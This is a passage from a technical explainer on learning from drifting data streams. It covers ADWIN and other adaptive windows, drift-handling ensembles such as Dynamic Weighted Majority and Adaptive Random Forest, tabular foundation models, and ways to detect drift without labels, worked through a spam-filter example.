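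Helmbold and Long also proved that when the rule is a flat boundary or a box with sides parallel to the axes, no learner can tolerate a drift rate above a constant times ε²/d, even with unlimited computing power. Their simple method is therefore within a logarithmic factor of the best possible for both families of rules.

The cube-root formula gives a stricter limit on the drift rate, of order ε³/d, because it allows for noisy labels. With or without noise, a window of w examples must be long enough to learn from but short enough that the concept moves by no more than about ε within it, so the tolerable drift rate is about ε/w. The learner needs about d/ε examples without noise, which gives a limit of ε²/d, and about d/ε² with noise, which gives ε³/d. For d = 10 and a target error of 0.1, the two limits are 0.001 and 0.0001 per example, ignoring constants and logarithms. Spam filtering is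 a noisy case because messages with identical features can have different labels.

### When the drift rate is unknown

The formula for the best window depends on r, which nobody knows for a real stream. Estimating r directly is often impossible, because each distribution may supply only one example before it changes. Mazzetto and Upfal instead test whether a longer window would help. They start with the latest example and consider doubling the window. Going from w to 2w examples cuts the statistical error by about 29%. It also adds some drift error, but no more than the difference between the average distributions of the two windows, which they can estimate from the data.

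To decide whether to double a window of w examples, the method finds the rule whose measured error rate differs most between the last w and the last 2w examples. If that difference is no more than four times a margin of order 1/√w, the method doubles the window. Otherwise it stops and keeps w, since a larger difference implies that some examples in the longer window came from a distribution far from the current one.

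With high probability, the resulting error is within a constant factor of the bound for the best window, apart from a very small logarithmic term. If there is no drift, the learner uses at least half of the data and loses little accuracy. A source that keeps moving back and forth between two similar states can still support a long window, because the usable length depends on how far the distributions in the window are from the current one.

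The proof multiplies the statistical error by a large constant, 21, so the result is a better guide to how the error scales than to its size in practice. The method also assumes independent examples and must find the largest difference over a whole family of rules, which can be hard to compute. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) applies the adaptive approach to estimating how often each of a set of discrete values occurs. Its algorithm also estimates the statistical error from the data, which can give a tighter limit when the distribution is simple.

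### Fixed windows and exponential forgetting

Many stream learners use a fixed window, which drops its oldest example whenever a new one arrives. Khan and Sadaoui describe a common arrangement in which such a window supplies the training data after an alarm. The window can still contain examples from before the change. Suppose a spam filter's window holds the last 1,000 messages with links. The spam share of messages with links falls from 80% to 30%, and the alarm comes 100 such messages later. The window then holds 900 messages from the old concept and 100 from the new one. Since 75% of them are spam, a filter retrained on the window would still treat links as a sign of spam.

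Exponential forgetting gradually reduces the weight of each example as it ages, with no cutoff. *Dealing with Change*, a chapter of the textbook for the MOA stream-learning software, uses the same moving average that ECDD applies to errors, with α as the weight of the newest value. An example from k steps ago has a weight of α(1 − α)^k. The learner stores only the current average, not the examples, which saves a great deal of memory.

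With α = 0.002, the exponential average is as noisy as the average over a window of 999 examples, and the data in both have the same average age. But after the abrupt drop in the spam share from 80% to 30%, the window of 1,000 link messages needed about 600 new ones to change its rule, while the exponential average needs about 460. After 1,000 new messages, the window contains nothing from the old concept, but old messages still make up about 13% of the weight in the exponential average.

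A model can forget in this way if it consists of simple statistics. Naive Bayes, for example, classifies a message using counts of each feature in each class, and a decaying average can replace each count. The user still has to choose α, which raises the same difficulty as choosing w. The Kalman filter, another method in the MOA textbook, recalculates the weight of new data at every step from the variance of random movement in the true value and the variance of measurement noise. The filter works well only if the user has good estimates of both variances.

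### FLORA's growing and shrinking window

Gerhard Widmer and Miroslav Kubat's *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* (1996) describes FLORA2, a program that changes the length of its window as it learns. It keeps three sets of simple descriptions, such as "small and red". The first set matches only positive examples in the window, the second only negative ones, and the third some of each. When an example enters or leaves the window, the program updates its counts of matching examples and moves descriptions between the sets, so forgetting an example undoes its effect on the model. For instance, if the only negative example that matched "small and red" drops out, that description can return to the first set.

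FLORA2 sets the window length from its recent accuracy and from how many positive examples the first set of descriptions covers relative to its complexity. If accuracy is poor and falling, or if it needs complicated descriptions to cover a few examples, FLORA2 treats this as a sign of drift and drops the oldest fifth of the window. If the descriptions are simple and accurate, it keeps the window the same length, or shortens it by one example at a time when they are extremely stable. In all other cases it lets the window grow, on the assumption that more data is needed.

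These rules are sensible heuristics, but the user must set their thresholds, and they offer no guarantee about false alarms. Noise can lower accuracy and make FLORA2 discard good data. To address two of these weaknesses, Widmer and Kubat developed FLORA3, which stores descriptions of earlier concepts and checks them again when the context seems to change, and FLORA4, which uses confidence intervals to tolerate noise.

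### ADWIN

ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", uses a statistical test to decide when to shorten the window. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced it in *Learning from Time-Changing Data with Adaptive Windowing* (2007). ADWIN tries every possible length, whereas some detectors that compare two windows need the user to fix a length in advance. For example, STEPD compares the error rate in a recent window of chosen length with the overall rate, as Lu and colleagues explain.

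ADWIN's window contains numbers between 0 and 1, such as the 0s and 1s of an error record. After adding each new value, ADWIN checks every split of the window into an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁. If, for any split, the two averages differ by at least that split's threshold ε_cut, ADWIN signals a change in the underlying average and drops old data. Otherwise, the window keeps growing.

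For a window of n = n₀ + n₁ values and a confidence parameter δ, the basic threshold is

ε_cut = √( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁.

This has the same form as the Hoeffding margin in HDDM. To correct for testing so many splits, ADWIN allows each one only a δ/n chance of a false result, which puts the factor n inside the logarithm.

With δ = 0.002 and two halves of 500 values, m is 250 and the logarithm is about 14.5, so the threshold is √(14.5/500), or about 0.17. An error rate of 10% in the older half and 27% in the newer half would just reach it. With two halves of 5,000, the threshold falls to about 0.06. Uneven splits need larger differences: if the newest 50 of 1,000 values form the second part, their average must differ from that of the other 950 by about 0.39. ADWIN can therefore detect a large jump from a few examples but needs more to detect a small one.

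If errors occur at their expected rates, ADWIN takes about 225 messages to detect a jump in the error rate from 10% to 30% after 1,000 calm messages, and about 215 after 10,000. A long calm period does not slow ADWIN as it slows DDM, because ADWIN always tests some split at or near the change. HDDM needed only about 90 messages for the same jump, but it tests a single split and its threshold is not adjusted for repeated testing.

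Bifet and Gavaldà proved two guarantees for ADWIN when the values are independent. If the true average is constant throughout the window, the probability that ADWIN shortens the window at a given step is at most δ. If the true averages on the two sides of some split differ by more than 2ε_cut, then with probability at least 1 − δ ADWIN shortens the window to the newer part or less. Lu and colleagues write that δ limits both false positives and false negatives, but the limit on false negatives covers only large changes. With 500 values in each half of the window, the true averages must differ by more than 0.34 for it to apply.

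The first guarantee is also weaker than it may look, because it applies to one step at a time. With δ = 0.002, it would still allow a false cut about every 500 messages. The actual rate is usually far lower because Hoeffding's inequality is loose, but the MOA textbook notes that this looseness also makes tests built on the inequality slow to detect changes. The textbook calls the usual independence assumption dubious, too. A burst of related errors can mislead ADWIN as it misleads ECDD, and some researchers argue that comparing windows can itself create the drift that a detector reports.

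In practice, Bifet and Gavaldà use a threshold that takes account of the variance σ² of the values in the window:

ε_cut = √( (2/m) σ² ln(2n/δ) ) + (2/(3m)) ln(2n/δ).

Rare errors have low variance, so this version can detect smaller changes when the model is accurate. At an error rate of 10%, the threshold for two halves of 500 falls from 0.17 to about 0.14, and for two halves of 5,000 from 0.06 to about 0.04. The formula relies on a normal approximation, so the strict guarantee no longer applies.

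Storing every value and testing every split would take too much memory and time on a long stream. The practical version, ADWIN2, groups consecutive values into buckets and stores only the count and sum of the values in each. Each new value starts in its own bucket. When there are too many buckets of one size, ADWIN2 merges the two oldest of that size into one twice as large, so it summarizes older data more coarsely than recent data. With at most five buckets of each size, fewer than 100 buckets can summarize a million values. ADWIN2 tests only the splits that fall between buckets, so the number of tests, like the number of buckets, grows with the logarithm of the window length.

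When a split reaches the threshold, the usual software removes the oldest bucket and tests again until no remaining split reaches it. Some outdated values can remain, because the difference required for a cut is larger when the older part of the window is small. Under the basic threshold, roughly 200 results from before the jump from 10% to 30% could stay in the window long afterward.

ADWIN also limits its window under slow drift. If the error rate rises by 0.0001 with each message, the averages of the two halves of a window of w messages differ by 0.00005w. This difference reaches the basic threshold at about 2,300 messages, so the window cannot grow much longer. Apart from a logarithmic factor, this limit is proportional to r^(−2/3), where r is the drift rate, and so is the length of the best window. ADWIN therefore scales its window correctly without being given r, although the average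 over 2,300 messages still lags behind the current error rate by about 0.115.

A learner can monitor its errors with ADWIN and train on as many recent examples as the window contains. It can also use a separate ADWIN window for each statistic in a model. A naive Bayes spam filter could then discard old data for a phrase that spammers have just adopted without discarding it for other phrases.

### Keeping old examples that still hold

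All of these windows keep the most recent examples and discard older ones, even though drift may affect only some kinds of input. According to Žliobaitė, windows are generally better for sudden drift, while selecting individual examples suits gradual and recurring drift.

SAM-kNN, which Viktor Losing, Barbara Hammer and Heiko Wersing introduced in 2016, combines both approaches. This nearest-neighbour model labels a new input by a vote among the k most similar examples in memory, with closer examples counting for more. Its short-term memory is a window of recent examples. To set the window's length, the model compares the prequential error it would have made with the full window, the most recent half, the most recent quarter, and so on down to about 50 examples. It keeps the length with the lowest error.

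Examples that drop out of the short-term memory can move to a long-term memory, but only if they agree with recent data. For each recent example, the model deletes nearby old examples that have a different label, and it repeats this check whenever a new example arrives. How near they must be depends on how tightly recent examples with the same label cluster at that point. If one company changes how it writes its invoices, the model deletes old examples that conflict with the new invoices and keeps its examples of newsletters. When memory is full, the model compresses the long-term memory by replacing groups of similar examples that share a label with representative points.

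SAM-kNN makes each prediction with its short-term memory, its long-term memory or both combined, whichever has been most accurate recently. After an abrupt change, this is usually the short-term memory, so outdated examples in the long-term memory do little harm.

The long-term memory is most useful when a kind of input disappears and later returns with the same labels. A filter that sees no Christmas advertising from January to October can still recognize it in November, because nothing in between contradicted the old examples. If the labels reverse and later change back, the model will have deleted the old examples and must learn the original labels again.

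In *Efficient Data Stream Classification via Probabilistic Adaptive Windows*, Bifet, Read and colleagues keep some older examples without checking their labels. Whenever a new example arrives, each stored example has a small chance of being deleted. If that chance is one in a thousand, the memory holds about 1,000 examples on average, and about 5% of all examples survive for 3,000 steps. Most stored examples are recent, but a few older ones retain some information about earlier concepts. This takes less computation than SAM-kNN's checks, but some of the older examples will have labels that are no longer correct.

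## How do ensembles adapt to changing concepts?

A learner can keep information about past data in trained models as well as in a window of stored examples. An ensemble contains several models, called members, and usually combines their predictions by weighted vote. Members trained on different parts of the stream can represent different concepts, so the ensemble can respond to a change by shifting weight between them.

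Choosing between existing models is quicker than relearning one, because it takes few examples to see which of two models does better. Suppose one spam filter treats links as a sign of spam and another doesn't, and the share of messages with links that are spam drops from 80% to 30%. After 20 more messages with links, there is about a 95% chance that the second filter has the better record on them. The comparison would take no more messages if each filter relied on thousands of word counts, but relearning those counts would take far more. In the formula for the best window, choosing among k fixed models replaces the complexity d with roughly ln k, which is about 2.3 for ten models.

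Voting also helps when nothing changes. If three filters are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. In practice, members that trained on similar data share many of their mistakes, so the gain is smaller. Shifting weight works only if some member already fits the new concept. Otherwise the ensemble needs a new member, so every method has rules for adding, removing and weighting members.

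### One new member per chunk

Several early methods cut the stream into chunks of, say, 500 examples and train a new model on each. In the Streaming Ensemble Algorithm (SEA), which Nick Street and YongSeog Kim published in 2001, all members have equal votes. SEA tests each new decision tree on the next chunk, which the tree has not seen. The tree joins if the ensemble has room; otherwise, it can replace a member with a lower quality score. The score gives the most credit for correct answers where the ensemble's vote is close, since a single member can change the outcome there. Because votes are equal, SEA can adapt only by replacing members. After an abrupt change, an ensemble of 25 trees needs at least 13 chunks before trees trained on the new concept form a majority.

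The Accuracy Weighted Ensemble (AWE) of 2003 reweights all its members after each chunk. Khan and Sadaoui give the weight of member i as MSE_r − MSE_i. MSE_i is the member's mean squared error on the latest chunk, the average of (1 − p)², where p is the probability the member gave to the true label. MSE_r is the error of a model that knows only how common each class is. AWE drops members that do no better than this model, adds a member trained on the latest chunk, and keeps a fixed number of the best.

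In the mailbox, where 45% of messages are spam, the reference error is about 0.248. A member that gives the true label a probability of 90% for four messages in five, and 10% for the rest, has an error of 0.17 and a weight of 0.078. If drift cuts the four in five to three in five, the member's error rises to 0.33, above the reference, and it loses its vote. AWE therefore drops outdated members quickly, but an abrupt change can remove most of the ensemble at once.

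Choosing a chunk length poses the same problem as choosing a window length. The Accuracy Updated Ensemble (AUE), which Dariusz Brzezinski and Jerzy Stefanowski introduced in 2011, reduces the problem by continuing to train its more accurate members on later chunks. Short chunks then do less harm, because a member can learn from many of them. Like AWE, AUE adds a member per chunk and keeps the best k, but it weights each member by 1/(MSE_i + ε), where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The two errors in the example give weights of about 5.9 and 3.0, so a member that AWE would exclude still has about half the weight of a good one.

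Learn++.NSE (short for "nonstationary environments"), which Ryan Elwell and Robi Polikar published in 2011, keeps every member it trains. Each new member trains on the latest chunk, with extra weight on the examples that the current ensemble gets wrong. The method then measures every member's error rate e on that chunk, counts any old member's rate above 50% as 50%, and computes β = e/(1 − e). It averages β over the member's lifetime, with recent chunks counting for more, and sets the member's voting weight to ln(1/β). A steady error rate of 10% gives a weight of 2.2, and one of 50% gives zero. A member with zero weight stays in storage and regains influence if the concept it learned returns. The disadvantage is that the ensemble grows for as long as the stream lasts, and the method has to test every member on every new chunk.

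### Dynamic Weighted Majority

Online methods adapt without waiting for a full chunk of data. Dynamic Weighted Majority (DWM) trains all its members on every example and revises the ensemble at regular intervals. *Dynamic Weighted Majority* (Kolter and Maloof, 2007) lists four mechanisms: training members, weighting them, removing them, and adding new ones based on the whole ensemble's performance.

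At each update, if a member got the current example wrong, Dynamic Weighted Majority (DWM) multiplies that member's weight by a penalty factor, such as one half. It then rescales the weights so that the largest is 1 and removes members that fall below a threshold. If the ensemble's vote was wrong, DWM adds an untrained member with a weight of 1.

Suppose DWM updates after every message. Members A and B treat links as a sign of spam, and member C doesn't. The concept has just changed, and the next three messages all contain links.

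| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | | |
| After message 1 (legitimate) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 (new) | |
| After message 2 (legitimate) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | |
| After message 3 (spam) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 (new) |

On message 1, A and B outvote C by 1.5 to 0.5, and the ensemble is wrong. The penalty reduces A to 0.5 and B to 0.25. The largest weight is now 0.5, so rescaling doubles all three. Member D joins and trains on the message. On message 2, C and D outvote A and B by 2 to 1.5, so the ensemble is right, and only A and B lose weight. Message 3 is one of the 30% of link messages that are still spam. C and D get it wrong, and the penalty and rescaling undo the progress by returning A and B to the weights they had before message 2. This one noisy message also makes the ensemble add a member it didn't need.

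Less frequent updates create fewer unnecessary members and give new ones time to learn, but they also let outdated members last longer. The default settings in scikit-multiflow, a Python library for stream learning, are an update every 50 examples, a penalty factor of 0.5 and a removal threshold of 0.01. After the real drift in the mailbox, the old rule is wrong about 40% of all messages and the best new rule about 20%. With these settings, if the old member learned nothing in the meantime, it would lose half of its relative weight about every 250 messages. It would fall below 0.01 after seven such losses, or about 1,750 messages.

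Kolter and Maloof (2003) tested Dynamic Weighted Majority (DWM) on two standard sets of artificial concepts and found that it learned drifting concepts almost as well as its base algorithm learned each concept separately.

### Hoeffding trees and online bagging

The members of a stream ensemble are often Hoeffding trees, which Pedro Domingos and Geoff Hulten introduced in 2000. An ordinary decision tree chooses its questions by going through the stored data repeatedly. A Hoeffding tree grows from a single pass and stores only counts. Each leaf counts how often every feature value occurs with every label, and uses these counts to estimate each feature's information gain, the amount by which asking about that feature would reduce uncertainty about the label. The leaf splits on the best feature when its gain exceeds the second best by more than

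ε = √( R² ln(1/δ) / (2n) ),

where n is the number of examples at the leaf, δ is the accepted chance of error, and R is 1 for two classes. In the original mailbox, asking about links gains about 0.40 bits. If the next-best feature gains 0.25 and δ is one in ten million, the leaf needs about 370 messages before it can split. (Information gain isn't a simple average, so the guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality doesn't strictly apply.)

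A Hoeffding tree doesn't revise a split after making it. Lourenço, Gama and colleagues (2025), in *In-context Learning of Evolving Data Streams with Tabular Foundational Models*, point out that later splits can only subdivide the region their parent covers, so an outdated split near the root affects everything below it. The Hoeffding Adaptive Tree monitors the error at its nodes with ADWIN. When the error at a node rises, the tree grows an alternative branch alongside the old one, and replaces the old branch if the new one proves more accurate.

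Bagging makes members differ by training each on a random resample of the dataset, in which some examples appear several times and others not at all. That isn't possible on a stream, where the whole dataset is never available. Nikunj Oza and Stuart Russell's online bagging, published in 2001, instead draws a random number k for each member whenever an example arrives, and the member trains on the example k times. The numbers come from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, which closely matches resampling a large dataset. Each member skips about 37% of the stream because it draws a zero for those examples. The members have equal votes, and online bagging has no rule for replacing them after drift.

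Leveraging bagging, from 2010, monitors each member with an ADWIN detector. When any detector signals a change, a new model replaces the member with the highest error. The method also raises the Poisson mean to 6, so a member skips only about one example in 400 and trains on each example six times on average. Hoeffding trees then grow faster, partly because their test treats six copies of a message as six separate messages. This weakens the guarantee further, but a tree that has just restarted becomes useful sooner.

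### Adaptive Random Forest

Adaptive Random Forest (ARF), which Heitor Murilo Gomes and colleagues introduced in 2017, combines these ideas. Every tree is a Hoeffding tree that trains on each example a Poisson-distributed number of times, again with a mean of 6. To choose a split, a leaf compares only a random subset of the features, typically about √m of the m available, or roughly ten out of 100. The trees therefore rely on different features, and if spammers change one habit, trees that mainly use other features may still work well.

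In an adaptive random forest (ARF), two change detectors, usually both ADWIN, monitor the errors of each tree. When the more sensitive one issues a warning, ARF starts a background tree, which trains on the incoming examples but doesn't vote. If the stricter detector then raises an alarm, the background tree replaces the old one. DDM similarly uses a warning to prepare a replacement for its single model, but ARF does this separately for each tree, so a false alarm replaces only one tree. ARF is both passive and active, because its trees learn from every example and also have their own change detectors, though Khan and Sadaoui list it as passive.

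Each tree's vote has a weight equal to its accuracy since the tree was last replaced. This works well if the detectors catch drift quickly, but otherwise the weights adjust slowly, because a long run of correct predictions before the drift keeps a tree's average high. Suppose the outdated trees in a forest of 100 still have a weight of about 0.85 from before the drift, and replacements that have learned the new concept have a weight of 0.80. At least 52 trees must be replaced before the new concept wins the vote.

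Drift in a small part of the data is even harder to handle, because each tree has a single weight for all inputs. If one company changes how it writes its invoices, a tree that gets them wrong can stay accurate on everything else and so keep its full weight, even on those invoices.

A forest also takes more computation than a single tree. *Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models On Data Streams* (Verma, Nowak-Assis and colleagues, 2026) reports average processing times of 0.32 milliseconds per example for a Hoeffding Adaptive Tree and 6.3 milliseconds for ARF. Memory use rises with the number of trees. If all the trees in a forest of 100 issue warnings at the same time, the forest has to store and train 200 trees.

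More members don't guarantee better predictions. Khan and Sadaoui compared ensembles of 15 members by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. On an artificial stream with abrupt changes, ARF reached 0.98, AWE 0.91, AUE 0.83 and DWM 0.80. On a stream of network traffic, AUE led with 0.87 and ARF came last with 0.63, while a single Hoeffding tree with ADWIN reached 0.77. The ensembles generally beat single models with detectors, but a window of only 50 examples may have lowered the single models' scores.

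*Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (Cabrera Martin, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025), a review of over 100 studies, concludes that adaptive ensembles consistently outperform static models. But static models are easy to beat, and Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) found in *The Window Dilemma* that ordinary batch learning often did better than methods designed for drift.

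### Reusing old models and anticipating change

A learner that keeps its old models doesn't have to relearn a concept when it returns. Learn++.NSE keeps all of them, while other methods try to store one model per concept. *A Probabilistic Framework for Adapting to Changing and Recurring Concepts* (2024) uses a repository of states, each with its own classifier. After a change, such a system has to determine whether the current concept matches a stored one or needs a new model.

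A system can compare two concepts by checking how often their models make the same predictions on recent examples, but the result depends on which examples arrive. A filter that blocks every message with a link and a filter that blocks nothing disagree on half of the mail if half of it contains links, but they agree on 95% of it in a month when only 5% does. The system could then merge two concepts that require different treatment of links. The detector and the search for a stored model can also conflict, for example when the detector signals a change but the current model is still the best match.

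Searching a large store of classifiers also takes time. *Recurring concept meta-learning for evolving data streams* proposes a faster system, called ECPF, and notes that frameworks for reusing classifiers rarely match the accuracy of the best ensembles.

A history of concepts can also help a learner prepare for the next change. *Mining in Anticipation for Concept Change* replaces the raw data history with a compact history of concepts, so a learner can look for patterns in their order. If January sales have nearly always followed Christmas advertising, a filter can prepare its January model in advance. In *Anticipating to Change*, Cano, Aguiar and Cano (2026) propose a more recent proactive approach for data streams.

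Whether a learner should switch models before the evidence arrives depends on how much accuracy it would lose by being wrong. In the mailbox example, switching to the rule that blocks nothing raises accuracy from 60% to 80% if the real drift has happened, but lowers it from 85% to 55% if it hasn't. Switching early therefore raises expected accuracy only if the probability of drift is above 60%. A learner that is less certain can keep the new model on standby. It can't use past concepts to predict one that has never occurred.

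In forecasting, the learner may have to anticipate drift because feedback arrives late. If a model predicts demand over the next 24 hours, its latest complete training example is a day old. *Proceed*, the method in *Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2024), first updates the model on that example. It then estimates how far the concept has moved since, and a second network converts this estimate into a change in the model's parameters. The adjusted model makes the forecast, and the parameters then return to their previous values, so errors in the estimate don't build up. The second network learns from artificial drifts constructed from historical data. The method assumes that the direction and size of a drift indicate how the parameters should change, which may not hold for kinds of drift absent from that data.

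### Pretrained models that adapt through their context

A recent alternative, the tabular foundation model, needs no training on the stream. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, pretrained on a very large number of artificial tables. It receives a set of labelled rows, called its context, and an unlabelled row, and predicts the missing label in one pass. The operator can adapt it to drift without changing its parameters, just by replacing old rows in the context with new ones.

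Lourenço and colleagues tested the first version of TabPFN, one such model, with a context of 1,000 examples. The latest 750 formed a short-term memory. Examples that dropped out of it moved to a long-term memory of 250, where the oldest example of the most common class was discarded to keep the classes balanced. TabPFN's average prequential accuracy on seven real streams was 82.8%, compared with 77.5% for ARF and 78.9% for Streaming Random Patches, a similar forest in which each tree uses a fixed random subset of the features. The researchers tuned the forests, but not TabPFN, for each dataset. The forests could still match TabPFN during long stable periods.

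In October 2026, Verma and colleagues compared 16 methods on five real streams and four artificial ones, with abrupt, gradual, incremental and recurring drift. For models with a context, the context held at most 1,000 examples. The table shows some of the results.

| Method | Average accuracy | Time per example |
|---|---|---|
| TabFM, most recent examples | 86.9% | 167 ms |
| TabICL v2, most recent examples | 86.0% | 58 ms |
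| TabPFN v1, most recent examples | 80.5% | 103 ms |
| TabPFN v1, short- and long-term memory | 80.4% | 127 ms |
| Streaming Random Patches | 80.3% | 8.5 ms |
| Adaptive Random Forest | 79.1% | 6.3 ms |
| Leveraging bagging | 75.2% | 3.3 ms |
| Hoeffding Adaptive Tree | 69.4% | 0.3 ms |

TabFM, a Google model with 1.64 billion parameters, was the most accurate on eight of the nine streams. Much of the advantage seems to come from a model's design and pretraining, because TabICL v2 beat TabPFN v1 by more than five points with almost the same number of parameters. The long-term memory that Lourenço and colleagues used made practically no difference, and TabPFN's lead over the forests nearly disappeared on these streams. The ranking doesn't favour the team's own methods, since its members include developers of that memory scheme and of several of the tree ensembles. But nine streams are few,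 and the differences between the leading models were not statistically significant.

A version of TabPFN pretrained on tables whose distribution shifts over time averaged 83.8%, three points more than the original at the same size. It was also the only model to beat TabFM on any stream, and it did so only on the artificial stream with abrupt drift.

Outdated examples are still a problem for pretrained models. On another artificial stream, Verma and colleagues measured how many new examples TabFM needed to regain 90% of its earlier accuracy after an abrupt change. It needed about 60 with 50 examples in its context, and about 600 with 1,000. Until then, much of the context still described the old concept. Once the concept had settled, the larger context gave a more accurate model, as a longer window does.

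The models are also expensive to run, because they process the whole context again for every prediction, even when only one row has changed. Verma and colleagues estimate that a million predictions cost about $26 with TabFM and $0.67 with ARF at September 2026 cloud prices. Predicting ten examples at once cut TabICL's time per example from 88 to 13 milliseconds on a stream of electricity-meter readings, with almost no loss of accuracy. However, the model can't predict the first example until the tenth arrives.

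An ensemble may help set the context length. In the same experiment on the artificial stream, the best fixed length gave TabFM an average accuracy of 88.6% around the first change. Switching between several lengths during the stream raised this to 90.7%, and a perfect choice in hindsight would have reached 92.8%. These results come from one stream and one random seed, and running several contexts side by side would multiply the computation needed for a method that is already slow.

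## What can be detected when labels are late, few or missing?

Error-based detectors need true labels to count mistakes, and ensembles need them to train and weight their members. On many streams, labels take weeks to arrive, cost too much to collect for every example, or never arrive. An operator can still monitor the inputs, but some changes don't show up in them.

Suppose a mailbox receives only newsletters and invoices, in equal numbers. At first every newsletter is spam, every invoice is legitimate, and a filter classifies them all correctly. Then the labels swap, because the user subscribes to the newsletters and fraudsters replace the invoices with fakes that look the same. The mail is still half newsletters and half invoices, so the distribution of inputs hasn't changed, but the filter's accuracy has dropped from 100% to zero.

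No test on inputs alone can detect this exchange. Any such test turns a set of inputs into an alarm or no alarm, and because the inputs have the same distribution before and after, the probability of an alarm is the same too. A test that caught the exchange 90% of the time would also raise a false alarm 90% of the time when nothing had changed. Le Cam's inequality gives the general limit. If P and Q are the distributions of the monitored data without and with drift, then

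P(false alarm) + P(missed drift) ≥ 1 − TV(P, Q),

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. Here it is zero, so no test does better than a coin toss.

The outputs of a model that isn't being updated don't help either, because they depend only on the inputs. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) simulated changes in P(Y | X) alone in two domains, and all of its label-free measures stayed exactly the same. This confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how often P(Y | X) changes alone in real streams.

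Even a few labels would reveal the exchange. Every labelled message after it shows an error, so if one message in a hundred is labelled, the first error appears after about 100 messages.

### Assumptions that make real drift visible

To detect real drift without labels, a method has to assume something about how inputs and labels change together, usually that real drift also changes the inputs. Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Time to Retrain?* that many methods advertised as concept drift detectors monitor only P(X) and depend on this assumption. It held in the earlier example where legitimate senders began to include links, which then appeared in 80% of the mail while accuracy fell to 55%. But virtual drift could produce the same rise in links and leave accuracy at 82%, and a test that monitors only links can't distinguish the two cases.

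A stronger assumption is label shift, where each class keeps the same distribution of inputs and only the class shares change. In the original mailbox, 8/9 of spam and 2/11 of legitimate mail contain a link. If the spam share is s, the share of messages with links is (8/9)s + (2/11)(1 − s). A rise in links from 50% to 60.6% then implies that the spam share has risen from 45% to 60%, and the probability of spam given a link from 80% to 88%. The operator has measured this real drift without new labels. If spammers had instead started to use more links, the same calculation would give the wrong answer.

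A learner can sometimes also track drift without new labels if the data moves slowly. If spam and legitimate mail form separate clusters that shift a little at a time, the learner can follow each cluster and keep using its original label. This fails if the clusters abruptly swap labels.

Past experience may also justify assuming that certain input changes indicate drift. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) considers a company that used to pay for labelled drift detection and can no longer afford it. The company can learn from its earlier records which input changes accompanied drift, then use those changes to detect drift without labels, as long as the relationship still holds.

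### Comparing old inputs with new ones

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares one feature at a time between an old window and a new one. F_old(x) and F_new(x) are the shares of examples in each window whose value is below x, and the test statistic is the largest gap between them, max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|. With large samples and a continuous feature, the gap expected by chance doesn't depend on the feature's distribution, so converting the gap into a p-value requires no simulation. With 250 examples in each window, a gap of about 0.12 is significant at the 5% level.

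But with 100 independent features, at least one would pass that threshold by chance more than 99% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of features, which raises the required gap to about 0.18. The test also misses changes in how features combine. Suppose half of all messages contain a link and half have an attachment. If the two used to appear together and now never do, each feature still appears in half of all messages.

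Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole examples. It uses a kernel, k, a measure of similarity that is often close to 1 for nearly identical examples and close to 0 for very different ones. The squared statistic is

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new).

The test statistic is large when examples are more similar within each window than between the two windows. To find out how large it could be by chance, the test repeatedly shuffles examples between the windows and recalculates it. Hinder and colleagues used 2,500 shuffles in their experiments.

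D3, the Discriminative Drift Detector, trains a classifier to tell old examples from new ones. Gözüaçık, Büyükçakır and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Unsupervised concept drift detection with a discriminative classifier* for any stream model that has no drift detector of its own. The statistic is the classifier's AUC, which is near 0.5 if the old and new examples are indistinguishable. After the mailbox's virtual drift, where the share of mail with links rises from 50% to 90%, a classifier that uses only links has an AUC of 0.70. After the real drift, its AUC is 0.5. The choice of classifier also determines which changes D3 can detect. The default, logistic regression, did no better than guessing when Hinder and colleagues changed only the correlation between features.

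IBDD, the Image-Based Drift Detector, turns each window into a greyscale picture and measures how much the pixels differ between windows. *Concept drift detection in delayed and partially labeled data streams* (Alencar, Cassales and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with comparing each feature's distribution separately. But if each pixel is one feature of one example, the average squared difference depends only on the features' means and variances, so the detector would miss a change that affected only the correlations between features.

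*Towards Non-Parametric Drift Detection via Dynamic Adapting Window Independence Drift Detection (DAWIDD)* (Hinder, Artelt and Hammer, 2020) introduces a method that directly tests whether data and arrival time are independent. It builds a matrix K_X of similarities between examples and a matrix K_T of their closeness in time. The test statistic is trace(K_X H K_T H), where H subtracts row and column averages. It is large when examples that arrive close together also look alike. Shuffling the arrival times shows how large it would be by chance. *A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains* (2019) describes an earlier method that used an independence test in ADWIN instead of splitting the data into two windows.

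DAWIDD doesn't need a split either, which helps when a concept disappears and returns. If a window contains concept A, then B, then A again, a split in the middle of B produces two halves with the same average distribution, and a two-window test detects no drift. But DAWIDD usually needs more data to reach the same certainty.

The table gives approximate costs for n examples with d features.

| Test | Main cost | Effect of many irrelevant features |
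|---|---|---|
| KS | Sorting n values for each of d features | More false alarms, or a larger required gap after correction |
| MMD | About n² comparisons, plus the shuffles | Irrelevant features dominate the similarities and hide the change |
| D3 | Training and testing a classifier | The classifier finds it harder to pick out the change |
| IBDD | One pass over n × d pixels | A change in a few features is averaged over the whole picture |
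| DAWIDD | About n² comparisons, plus the shuffles | Similarities between examples become less informative, as in MMD |

Feature selection can reduce these problems, but it requires some idea of where the drift will occur. DAWIDD can run faster by using each example's position in the window as its arrival time, because K_T and its shuffled versions are then the same for every window.

### Harmful and harmless shifts

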